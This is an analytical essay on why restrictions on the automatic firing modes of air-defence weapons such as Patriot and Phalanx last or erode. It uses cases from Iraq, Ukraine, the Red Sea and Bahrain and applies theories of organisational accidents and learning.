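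Dmytro does not name a firing mode. "We launch" suggests that a person commands the shot, but one second is not enough to query a track, look up its history or call another unit. A crew working at that speed can be in semi-automatic mode and still do little more than press a button. He also said that he had much less time against real missiles than in the simulators in the United States, and that he needed about a year of combat shifts to feel confident. That fits Hawley's complaint that the US Army moved operators on before they became proficient.

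Ukrainian officials have used the word "automatic" about Patriot, but apparently to describe how it calculates an intercept, which its computer does whether or not a person approves the shot. According to Euromaidan Press' *Patriot air defenses struggle to track Russia’s modified missiles*, the air force spokesman Yuriy Ihnat explained that missiles which swerve on approach are harder to track because Patriot "operates in automatic mode" and has trouble calculating the intercept point. In Komersant's *How Patriots overcome new tactics to evade Russian missiles* (2025), Ihnat says that Patriot "automatically calculates" the flight path and the meeting point.

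The swerving may even be a reason to use less automation. Kyiv Post, summarising a report in The Times of London, writes that Ukrainian operators often disable automatic targeting against newer Russian missiles and wait until the last possible moment to engage. A late shot gives the missile less time to change course after the interceptor launches, but it also leaves less time for a second attempt, so it is risky and takes experience. "Automatic targeting" might mean automatic engagement mode or some narrower function.

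By contrast, the defence trade publication Army Recognition says familiarity with automatic engagement modes was especially relevant in ballistic missile attacks, because human reactions alone would be too slow. Both accounts can be true if crews change modes depending on the target. A crew might let the computer fire at a dense group of predictable missiles and take over for one that manoeuvres.

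### Did Gulf crews leave the computer to fire?

The Times report contains the most direct public claim that crews under attack gave up control. In Kyiv Post's summary, unnamed analysts suggest that Gulf crews often left their systems in automatic mode when they took cover, while Ukrainian operators stayed at their posts and controlled engagements by hand. UNITED24 Media repeats the claim but relies on the same report, so it isn't an independent source.

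If the claim is right, those crews had gone beyond supervisory control. A person in a shelter can't stop a shot, so the only human control left would be whatever the crew had entered before leaving. An attacker wants to destroy the air defences first. Dmytro's battery has guns and short-range missiles to protect it from drones, but a crew without that protection has a good reason to leave the vehicle.

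However, the claim omits the names of the countries, and "Gulf crews" may mean the Gulf states' own forces, not American ones. It also omits which mode the crews used before the attack. Crews who already used automatic mode in peacetime would not have loosened any restrictions when the missiles arrived. The Ukrainian advisers who supplied much of the report were also promoting their own methods, at a time when President Zelensky described Ukraine's expertise as a valuable "card".

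Others rate that expertise highly. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at a British think tank, called Ukraine "unquestionably one of the leaders in the world" in air defence command and control, according to RUSI's *Lessons US and Gulf could learn from Ukraine’s air defence warriors* (2026). Their reputation makes the advisers worth listening to, but it isn't evidence of what mode a particular battery was in.

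The scale of the attacks gave crews a reason to use automation. Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) counted almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shahed drones fired at Gulf countries between 28 February and 30 March. Defenders had used at least 2,400 interceptors, close to the Gulf countries' known prewar stocks.

### Running out of interceptors

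Those stocks matter because a shortage of missiles has the opposite effect, pushing commanders to have a person decide what is worth shooting at. A Ukrainian officer told The Times that Gulf defenders were firing as many as eight Patriot interceptors, which cost over $3 million each, at one target. Ukrainian crews typically fire one or two. In Ukrainska Pravda's *One missile per target* (2026), a Patriot commander named Oleksandr says his crew uses one even when the engagement rules provide for two to four.

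Suppose that each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, independently of the others, and that a battery has 100 of them. The number of attackers it stops then depends on how many it fires at each:

| Interceptors per target | Stopped out of 10 attackers | Stopped out of 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 80 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 48 |
| 8 | Nearly 10 | About 12 |

Firing more interceptors at each target is clearly better against a single small raid, but in a long campaign a battery that does this runs out after a dozen targets. The right policy depends on what the enemy will send next week, and a crew or its commanders may have some idea of that.

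Software could in principle follow a rule that limits missile use, so a shortage does not strictly require human approval. But Dmytro's unit also leaves drones entirely to other weapons and saves its missiles for ballistic targets. This wartime restriction on what a Patriot may fire at held through mass attacks. It is meant to save missiles, but it may also protect aircraft, because a crew that fires only at ballistic missiles has fewer occasions to shoot at something slow and low.

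### The loss of a Ukrainian F-16

A Ukrainian Patriot may nevertheless have shot down a Ukrainian jet. On 26 August 2024, during a mass Russian missile and drone attack, one of the first F-16s Ukraine had received crashed, killing its pilot, Oleksii Mes. He was reportedly intercepting cruise missiles, a task that brings a fighter close to the targets ground batteries are firing at.

Early reports contradicted each other. The Kyiv Independent (2024) cited a Telegraph article in which an early investigation pointed to a Patriot, and a New York Times article in which two senior American officials called this unlikely. Three weeks later, Breaking Defense's sources suggested that the jet had flown through the debris of a missile that had already been shot down, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Media outlet names possible cause of F-16 crash in Ukraine in August* (2024). The Ukrainian air force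 didn't directly deny that a Patriot was involved, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says US experts are helping figure out why a Ukrainian F-16*.

Jillian Kay Melchior revived the friendly fire theory in a Wall Street Journal opinion column in February 2025. The EurAsian Times' *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine’s F-16 Fighter Jet* reports her explanation that the Patriots sent to Ukraine lacked the Link 16 data link because nobody then expected Ukraine to get F-16s, and that Western governments did not add it when they approved the jets. The Pentagon declined to comment on how it had configured the batteries.

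The EurAsian Times adds that Ukraine did not rely much on IFF. Russia and Ukraine had both started the war with similar Soviet-designed aircraft, and Ukraine still made little use of IFF after the F-16 arrived. If so, a Patriot crew would have lacked both of its best ways to recognise the jet during a mass attack, with perhaps seconds to decide.

That account is plausible but far from established. It depends on anonymous sources, as do the debris theory and the American denials. Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation ordered 11 forensic examinations, including one of the flight recorder data, according to Ukrinform's *SBI investigating circumstances of F-16 crash*, but it has published no results. None of the reports identifies the Patriot's firing mode. If debris destroyed the jet, a different firing mode would not have helped identify the aircraft. If a Patriot destroyed it, the missing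 data link seems a likelier explanation than automation.

Ukraine later got the link, and its jets and air defences now share data in real time, according to Euromaidan Press. The link filled a gap in data sharing without reducing automatic firing authority.

### Ships in the Red Sea

The Houthi attacks on shipping and warships, which began in late 2023, put American crews under similar pressure for more than a year. The time a crew has to respond depends on how far away its radar can detect a low-flying missile. With a radar 15 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 25 km away. At just under the speed of sound, it then arrives in about a minute and a half. A practised crew can approve a shot in that time if it identifies the missile quickly.

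Phalanx has to work at much closer range. In January 2024, CNN reported that the destroyer USS Gravely had used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi cruise missile that came within about a mile. Such a missile covers a mile in five or six seconds. That is too little time to discuss whether to fire, so the gun was probably set to fire automatically, though this is an inference. Even so, this would not be a wartime loosening of restrictions, because the Navy designed Phalanx to work this way.

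A captain would truly loosen the restrictions by switching on Auto-Special, the automatic firing setting of Aegis. The Navy has not published which settings its ships used in the Red Sea. The best public evidence comes from the Gettysburg, whose captain still made the firing decision himself in December 2024, after more than a year of Houthi attacks. But those attacks had made him readier to believe that two returning jets were missiles. Pressure can therefore lower the standard of proof for firing even when every formal restriction stays in place.

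### The explosion over Bahrain

Before dawn on 9 March 2026, ten days into the war with Iran, an explosion injured 32 people, four seriously, and damaged about 60 homes in Mahazza, a neighbourhood on the Bahraini island of Sitra. The injured included a 17-year-old girl with head and eye wounds, two young children with leg injuries and a two-month-old baby, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm.

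US Central Command blamed an Iranian drone for the March 9 incident and called reports of a failed Patriot a "LIE". Twelve days later, a Bahraini government spokesperson said a Patriot had been involved after all, and had saved lives by intercepting a drone in the air (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026, *Exclusive-Bahrain cites Patriot interception in March 9 Iranian drone incident*).

Three researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California had meanwhile reconstructed the event from videos and satellite images. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, conclude with "moderate-to-high confidence" that a US-operated Patriot interceptor passed over the neighbourhood at the time of the explosion, and believe that it caused most of the damage. Their argument runs as follows:

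1. A video filmed near a Patriot site at Riffa, about 7 km from Mahazza, shows an interceptor flying unusually low. The smoke trail of an earlier one rises much more steeply.
2. The interceptor disappears behind a building whose top is 2 degrees above the camera. At a distance of 5.4 to 6.1 km, that puts it about 240 metres above the sea and still descending.
3. A flash follows 1.3 seconds later. At the interceptor's estimated speed it would have travelled another 1.4 to 1.7 km, which brings it roughly over the damaged homes.
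4. The damage is spread over several streets and there is no crater. A Shahed drone normally explodes where it hits the ground. Fragments also struck a house 120 metres further along the interceptor's path.
5. The site has held a Patriot battery since at least 2009, and Bahrain had no Patriots of its own before 2024. Its layout also resembles American sites elsewhere in the Gulf.

The fifth step is the least direct because it identifies the operator from the age and appearance of the site. The other steps have withstood scrutiny. The Jerusalem Post (2026), which carried Reuters' investigation, reports that two targeting experts and a Patriot missile researcher found no reason to dispute the conclusion. A digital forensics specialist saw no obvious sign that the video was fake.

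It is less clear why the interceptor exploded there. Lewis and colleagues consider four explanations, and the firing mode would matter in only some of them:

| Explanation | Support | Would the firing mode matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The second of two interceptors malfunctioned | The researchers find it most plausible; Bahrain rejects it | Hardly, because the weapon failed after launch |
| The interceptor hit a real drone low over the homes | Bahrain's account | Perhaps, because a person could have refused so risky a shot |
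| The interceptor chased a false radar track | The researchers consider it possible | Yes, if the computer fired without approval |
| The interceptor missed and a drone exploded separately | Closest to Central Command's account; the researchers find it unlikely | Hardly, because the drone did the damage |

Nobody has published evidence that the battery was in automatic mode, so the explosion can't count as a failure of that mode. A malfunction would fit the low flight path and the lack of drone debris. Patriot misfires are rare, but one missile hit a farm in Qatar in 2007. However, Reuters could not establish whether a drone was present, and witnesses were afraid to speak. Airwars still graded the cause as "contested" in July.

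The practice of firing two interceptors at each target deserves some of the attention that the firing mode gets. The second interceptor raises the chance of a hit, but it also doubles the number of missiles that can go wrong over a town. If the leading explanation is right, a crew following the Ukrainian practice of firing one missile per target might not have launched the missile that exploded over Mahazza.

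In their official responses, Bahrain and the United States announced no change to how the batteries fire. Bahrain would not say whose battery it was, and called any suggestion of a malfunction "factually incorrect". A senior US official told Reuters that the military "never targets civilians" but did not answer questions about the Patriot. Neither government could easily announce a restriction in response to an accident it denied.

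### Restrictions that held

Wartime restrictions sometimes survive, and commanders sometimes add them during a fight. The clearest case is the Air Force's decision in April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, to withhold firing authority from Patriot crews. But that restriction faced little pressure, because Iraq had few missiles left to fire.

The war in Ukraine is a harder test of these restrictions. If the reports of manual control are right, Ukrainian crews kept people in charge of firing under some of the heaviest missile attacks any Patriot battery has faced. They had particular reasons to do so, since interceptors were scarce, the enemy's missiles were designed to fool the computer, and the operators had years of practice. A crew without that practice might do worse under manual control than the software would.

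Commanders can also restrict the aircraft and leave the weapon free to fire. Safe corridors, routes where batteries may not fire, and no-fire zones around friendly bases are examples of this. Corridors work only if pilots keep to them and crews know where they are, and in 2003 the planners who routed the Tornado had not taken account of the Patriot batteries along the way. Moving most of the aircraft out of Al Udeid before the attack was simpler, and it meant the lieutenant could have full authority to fire with little danger to American pilots.

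Keeping aircraft out of the sky works for one evening with a warning beforehand. It is much harder in a long war, when fighters have to take off during attacks to shoot down drones, as they did over Kuwait in March 2026. Iran was still firing at Bahrain in November, when Reuters' *Bahrain says Iran strikes industrial facility as air defences intercept attacks* (2026) reported a missile and drone assault that injured two people. No air force can stop flying for nine months, so its pilots have to rely on air defence crews to recognise them.

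## Why do some restrictions last longer than others?

Restrictions on automatic firing have lasted from a few months to more than a decade. One possible explanation is that commanders keep a restriction only while it seems to do less harm than the accidents it prevents. Other explanations involve the organisations that run the weapons, who has the power to insist on a restriction, and whether engineers built it into the weapon.

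### What a restriction costs

Human review is worth having only if the mistaken shots it stops would do more harm than the real missiles it lets through. To turn this into a limit on the harm a restriction may do, let p be the chance that a track labelled hostile is hostile, and d how much review lowers the chance of interception. As before, c is the share of false labels that review catches, M the harm from a missed attack and F the harm from a fratricide.

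Firing without review costs less when:

p × d × M > (1 − p) × c × F

The left side is the expected harm from missiles that get through because of the review. The right side is the expected harm from mistaken shots that the review would have prevented. The two sides are equal when:

d = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × c × (F ÷ M)

This is the largest loss of interception chance that a commander should accept in exchange for review.

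In 2003, American Patriot batteries fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft. If a missed attack is as bad as a fratricide and review catches half of the misidentifications, then review is worth having as long as it lowers the chance of interception by less than about 11 percentage points, or (2 ÷ 9) × ½. A drop from 90% to 80% would be acceptable, but a drop from 90% to 75% would not.

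With 900 missiles and the same two false labels, the limit falls to about 0.1 percentage points. The review would then do more harm than good if it made a crew miss even one interception in 500.

These numbers are illustrative, and shooting down a friendly aircraft rarely does the same harm as missing a missile. The two Patriot shootdowns killed an average of 1.5 people. The Iraqi missile that hit a brigade headquarters on 7 April 2003 killed four. A Scud killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, after a timing error in Patriot's software that *Machine Failing* describes. If we count only deaths and keep the other 2003 figures, the limit is about 4 points when a missile that gets through kills four people and 0.6 points when it kills 28. Many such missiles kill nobody, so the true limit may be higher.

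False labels may also multiply during a heavy attack. CNAS points out that the number of chances for error depends on how often batteries encounter friendly aircraft, and air forces send up fighters to shoot down drones. If false labels rose to 200 while missiles rose to 900, the limit would stay at 11 points. False tracks caused by radar interference could grow even faster, because interference depends on the number of pairs of radars. Going from 10 radars close together to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

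A big attack therefore lowers the limit only if real missiles multiply faster than false labels. They probably did at Al Udeid, where few friendly aircraft were nearby. It is less clear that they did over Kuwait in 2026, when friendly fighters were in the air. But a big attack also raises d, because the same crew has to review more tracks in the same few minutes.

### Testing the rule on the cases

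The rule fits Phalanx well. The gun has only seconds to fire, so human review would prevent most of its interceptions. A navy should therefore keep the automatic mode even after an accident, as the American and Japanese navies apparently did after the one involving the Yugiri. Officials also halted live fire in exercises, which did not weaken defence because none of the targets in an exercise is a real missile.

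The Brimstone missile also fits this pattern. In Iraq and Afghanistan, a person had to watch the attack because there were civilian vehicles around and any vehicle the missile detected was unlikely to be an enemy target. The RAF used the autonomous mode against massed armour in Libya, where that likelihood was high.

For Patriot, the rule has to use commanders' estimate of p, because that is what they act on. Just as many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq the day before the Tornado loss as the day after, but commanders added a hold only after the loss. Before that, the Army had taught crews to trust the computer. If a commander believes that 99.9% of hostile labels are correct, the limit is 0.05 points, and hardly any review seems worthwhile. An accident corrects that belief, but a long quiet period could push the estimate up again even if the software has not improved.

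The answer also depends on whose losses matter most to the commander. Using the 2003 figures, an air force commander who regards a lost aircraft as ten times worse than a missed missile gets a limit of 111 points. That is more than the entire chance of interception, so this commander should insist on review however much it weakens the defence. An army commander who regards a missed missile as ten times worse than a lost aircraft gets a limit of 1.1 points. Both reason correctly from the same facts, so moving engagement authority from one service to another can change the decision even if the threat stays the same.

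Ukraine's Patriot crews reportedly keep more manual control even under very heavy attack. This may still fit the rule, because experienced operators may time their shots at manoeuvring missiles better than the computer does. If so, d is negative and human control improves the defence. The rule also leaves out the interceptors that a person saves by refusing a wasteful shot.

That flexibility is also a weakness. Outsiders can't measure any of the five quantities with confidence, so they can make the rule fit almost any outcome afterward. The rule is more useful for working out what would have to be true for a restriction to make sense.

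### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2007), a review of this research, attributes Perrow's "normal accidents" to two properties together. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts of the system affect each other in ways operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow each other quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack.

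Perrow developed the theory from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In CNAS's account, moisture from a leaky seal shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure-release valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

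The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 is a clear example of what Perrow had warned about, that backup measures can make a system more complex and so more dangerous. A false track, a mode setting and the new standby safeguard combined so that an order to get ready led to a launch.

The Tornado accident is a weaker example. *Machine Failing* notes that tests had already revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, so that part of the accident was predictable. It also finds that the conditions for competing theories often occur together. Patriot was complex and tightly coupled, its crews were inexperienced, and its developers had taken too little advice from users, so the accident alone does not show which problem mattered most.

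Perrow's theory mainly explains why accidents happen, but it also suggests why some restrictions don't last. Requiring a person to approve each shot adds slack. CNAS compares that person to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because a pause between shots keeps one failure from causing many. Under heavy attack, commanders have less time to spare and more reason to drop the requirement.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, says coupling can also change from day to day. An organisation may be loosely coupled on most days and tightly coupled in an emergency. A restriction on firing could then survive for years because it rarely gets in anyone's way, and disappear in one evening during an emergency. The cost rule predicts much the same thing, so we can't tell from the known cases which explanation is right.

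Perrow's categories are also hard to apply. Many scholars have treated commercial aviation as prone to normal accidents, but Roberto cites critics who say American air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, so trouble in one sector of airspace is unlikely to spread. If researchers cannot agree on how tightly coupled a system is, they will struggle to test predictions that depend on its coupling.

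### High-reliability organisations

Another group of researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Karlene Roberts, one of the researchers, found just under three deaths per 100,000 flight hours in carrier aviation.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe traced this record to five habits. People in these organisations treat small failures as possible signs of bigger ones, distrust simple explanations, pay attention to front-line work and prepare to recover from errors. In urgent situations, the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank.

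Some hospitals have turned these ideas into a procedure. A nurse who sees any warning sign on a list can call a team of experts to examine the patient, without first persuading a surgeon that something is wrong. Roberto reports that emergency calls for cardiac arrest fell substantially at many hospitals.

A restriction can last a long time even if the unit that operates the weapon is not a high-reliability organisation. Hawley judged in 2017 that Patriot units had never qualified as one, yet the Air Force's hold on their engagement authority is the longest-lasting restriction in the public record. A high-reliability organisation should still be good at keeping a useful restriction, because its members would keep noticing near misses and so remember why the restriction exists. High reliability might also explain whether people follow the restriction intelligently.

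The cruiser Gettysburg was escorting an aircraft carrier, the researchers' favourite example, when it shot down one of the carrier's own jets. The research dealt with flying from the carrier, not with the combat centre of an escort, so the shootdown doesn't refute it. But Roberto notes that researchers studied carriers in peacetime, when the main goal was to bring every pilot back safely. In the Red Sea, the Gettysburg's crew also had to stop missiles.

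### Practical drift

An organisation can gradually stop following a rule even when it means to keep it. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the accident partly to "practical drift", in which what people do slowly departs from written procedures.

The procedure required helicopter pilots to change radio frequency when they crossed from Turkey into the no-fly zone. On short trips over the border, pilots found it easier, and perhaps safer, to stay on the same frequency. Their replacements learned the habit instead of the rule. The habit caused no disaster for more than 1,000 days. Then other safeguards failed on the same morning, and it became one of the causes of the shootdown.

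Patriot crews similarly slid into automatic mode against the Army's original guidance. The helicopter pilots had ignored a rule that remained official, but the Army changed its Patriot guidance to match what crews were doing, and by 2002 it had made automatic engagement the default. After that, an inspector could not have caught a crew breaking the old rule.

Roberto describes a closely related idea, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance". Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA engineers found unexpected erosion in the rubber seals of the shuttles' booster rockets. Shuttles kept returning safely, so the engineers came to expect the damage and then to accept it. The Army's long tolerance of Patriot's misclassification fault followed much the same pattern.

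Crews drift away from a rule when they have repeated chances to skip it, which may help explain why the Air Force's restriction lasted. Helicopter crews crossed the border often, and every trip gave them a chance to save effort. American Patriot crews rarely fired at anything after 2003, so a rule about permission to fire seldom inconvenienced them. If this is right, a restriction on a rare action should outlast one on a daily chore. However, Patriot crews also rehearse engagements in drills, and outsiders cannot see what shortcuts they take there.

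### Learning and forgetting

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) offers a different reason for erosion. After a serious error, an organisation concentrates on safety, which competes with goals such as efficiency and innovation. As the memory of the error fades, the organisation returns its attention to those goals, until another error starts the cycle again.

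The researchers based this theory on NASA's loss of the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, then tested it on drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a medicine. After an error, companies applied for far fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. This caution declined over time.

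The study covers far more errors than anyone has documented for automatic weapons, and it follows the same organisations over time. But drug companies sell their products every day, while most air defence crews go years without firing. It is also hard to know when a decline in caution is a mistake, because a company that has fixed the cause of an error can reasonably return to other work, and so can an army that has corrected its software.

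Haunschild and her co-authors blame forgetting on staff turnover, complacency after a period without errors, reorganisation, investors and new leaders. The media, lobby groups and government agencies counteract it. Several of these pressures were present in the Army. Major General Michael Vane, who had started the inquiry into Patriot crews, left Fort Bliss less than a year after hearing its first results. The effort continued under his successor, Robert Lennox, who, Hawley writes, asked the researchers to carry on for at least another year.

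Turnover probably did more damage. If a third of the people in a Patriot unit leave each year, only 13% of those who were there for an accident remain after five years, and fewer than 2% after ten. That rate is an assumption, but the Army did move operators on before they became proficient. Restrictions that lasted from 2003 to 2017 must therefore have been maintained through orders, equipment or lessons for new crews, rather than by the original crews' memories.

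Training reform had no such protection. The Army's revised courses still covered the 2003 accidents, but a course can cover an accident without teaching the skill needed to prevent another.

The speed of the response may also matter. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* finds that delay in an organisation's response affects how well it learns in later cycles. The Air Force restricted Patriot during the war, and the restriction lasted. The Army's first big test of its reforms began three years later, and the training reforms mostly failed. This fits the model, but issuing an order is also much easier than training a new generation of expert operators.

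### Outside power, hardware and the return of the threat

Five restrictions described so far differ in who could enforce them, what form they took and what ended or loosened them:

| Restriction | Who could enforce it | Form | What ended or loosened it | Known duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance against Patriot's automatic mode, 1984 | The Army | Instruction | Scud attacks in 1991 | About seven years |
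| Air Force approval for Patriot shots, 2003 | The Air Force | Order | Delegation at Al Udeid in 2025 | At least 14 years |
| Weapon Safe on Patriot, after 2003 | The Army | Built in | Nothing reported | Unknown |
| Rules against Brimstone's autonomous mode | Commanders | Rules of engagement | Armoured targets in Libya in 2011 | Up to six years |
| Halt to live firing after the Yugiri accident, 1996 | American and Japanese officials | Order | Probably the end of the inquiry | Probably under five months |

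The Air Force's authority over the air campaign seems to have helped keep the restrictions on Patriot in place. Patriot had killed RAF and US Navy pilots, but an Air Force officer ran the campaign and was responsible for the safety of all coalition aircraft. The Air Force could therefore refuse permission to fire without having to persuade the Army to change its culture.

Other victims had much less influence. Iran had no say over the US Navy's rules after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, and the residents of Mahazza in Bahrain could not force restrictions on the Patriot battery near their homes. But a powerful victim is not enough to make a restriction last. American officials helped impose the halt after the Yugiri accident, but it probably ended within months.

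A restriction should last longer if it is built into the equipment. CNAS gives the example of C-RAM, a system that protects American bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its computer automatically creates a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and a person also has to approve each target. Engineers designed C-RAM after the 2003 accidents, and CNAS suggests that Patriot's record made having two safeguards attractive, though it cites no document showing this.

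C-RAM needs human approval to fire, although it uses a land-based version of the Phalanx gun, which can fire without approval at sea. This difference could exist even if no one drew a lesson from Patriot's friendly fire. Friendly aircraft are often near an air base, and a mortar round usually does less harm than an anti-ship missile, so the risk of a false shot matters more, relative to the risk of failing to fire, than it does on a ship.

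People can still bypass a safeguard built into hardware if the equipment has another mode that lacks it. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain grew used to running its navigation system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards, according to *Machine Failing*. In 2017 the ship hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The captain had found some of the automated functions hard to understand, so a badly designed safeguard may encourage people to bypass it.

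Brimstone's laser seeker allowed human control but did not require it, so the RAF could return to the autonomous mode once the rules allowed it. The form of a restriction does not alone determine how long it lasts, since an order can also last a long time, as the Air Force's did.

The return of the threat fits more cases than any other explanation, since three of the five restrictions were relaxed when Scuds, massed armour or Iranian missiles appeared. The pattern may be partly illusory, though, because journalists and officials publish far more about a weapon during a war than in peacetime.

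Five cases are also too few to separate the explanations. Outside power, built-in design, high turnover and a returning threat can each be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and five cases cover at most five. All three Patriot restrictions applied to an organisation with high turnover, so we can't learn the effect of turnover by comparing them. We might have learned more about hardware from Weapon Safe, but nobody outside the military knows how long crews kept using it.

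The two Patriot orders are the most similar restrictions, since both limited the same weapon and both were at least partly relaxed when ballistic missiles arrived. The first lasted about seven years and the second perhaps 22, but the missiles also took that long to arrive in each case, so outside power isn't needed to explain why the second order lasted longer.

Who controls a restriction may affect whether it returns after an attack. In 1991 the Army relaxed its own guidance, and automatic mode became normal after the war. In 2025 the Air Force delegated its authority to a lieutenant for one evening and could have taken it back the next morning. No public source shows whether it did.
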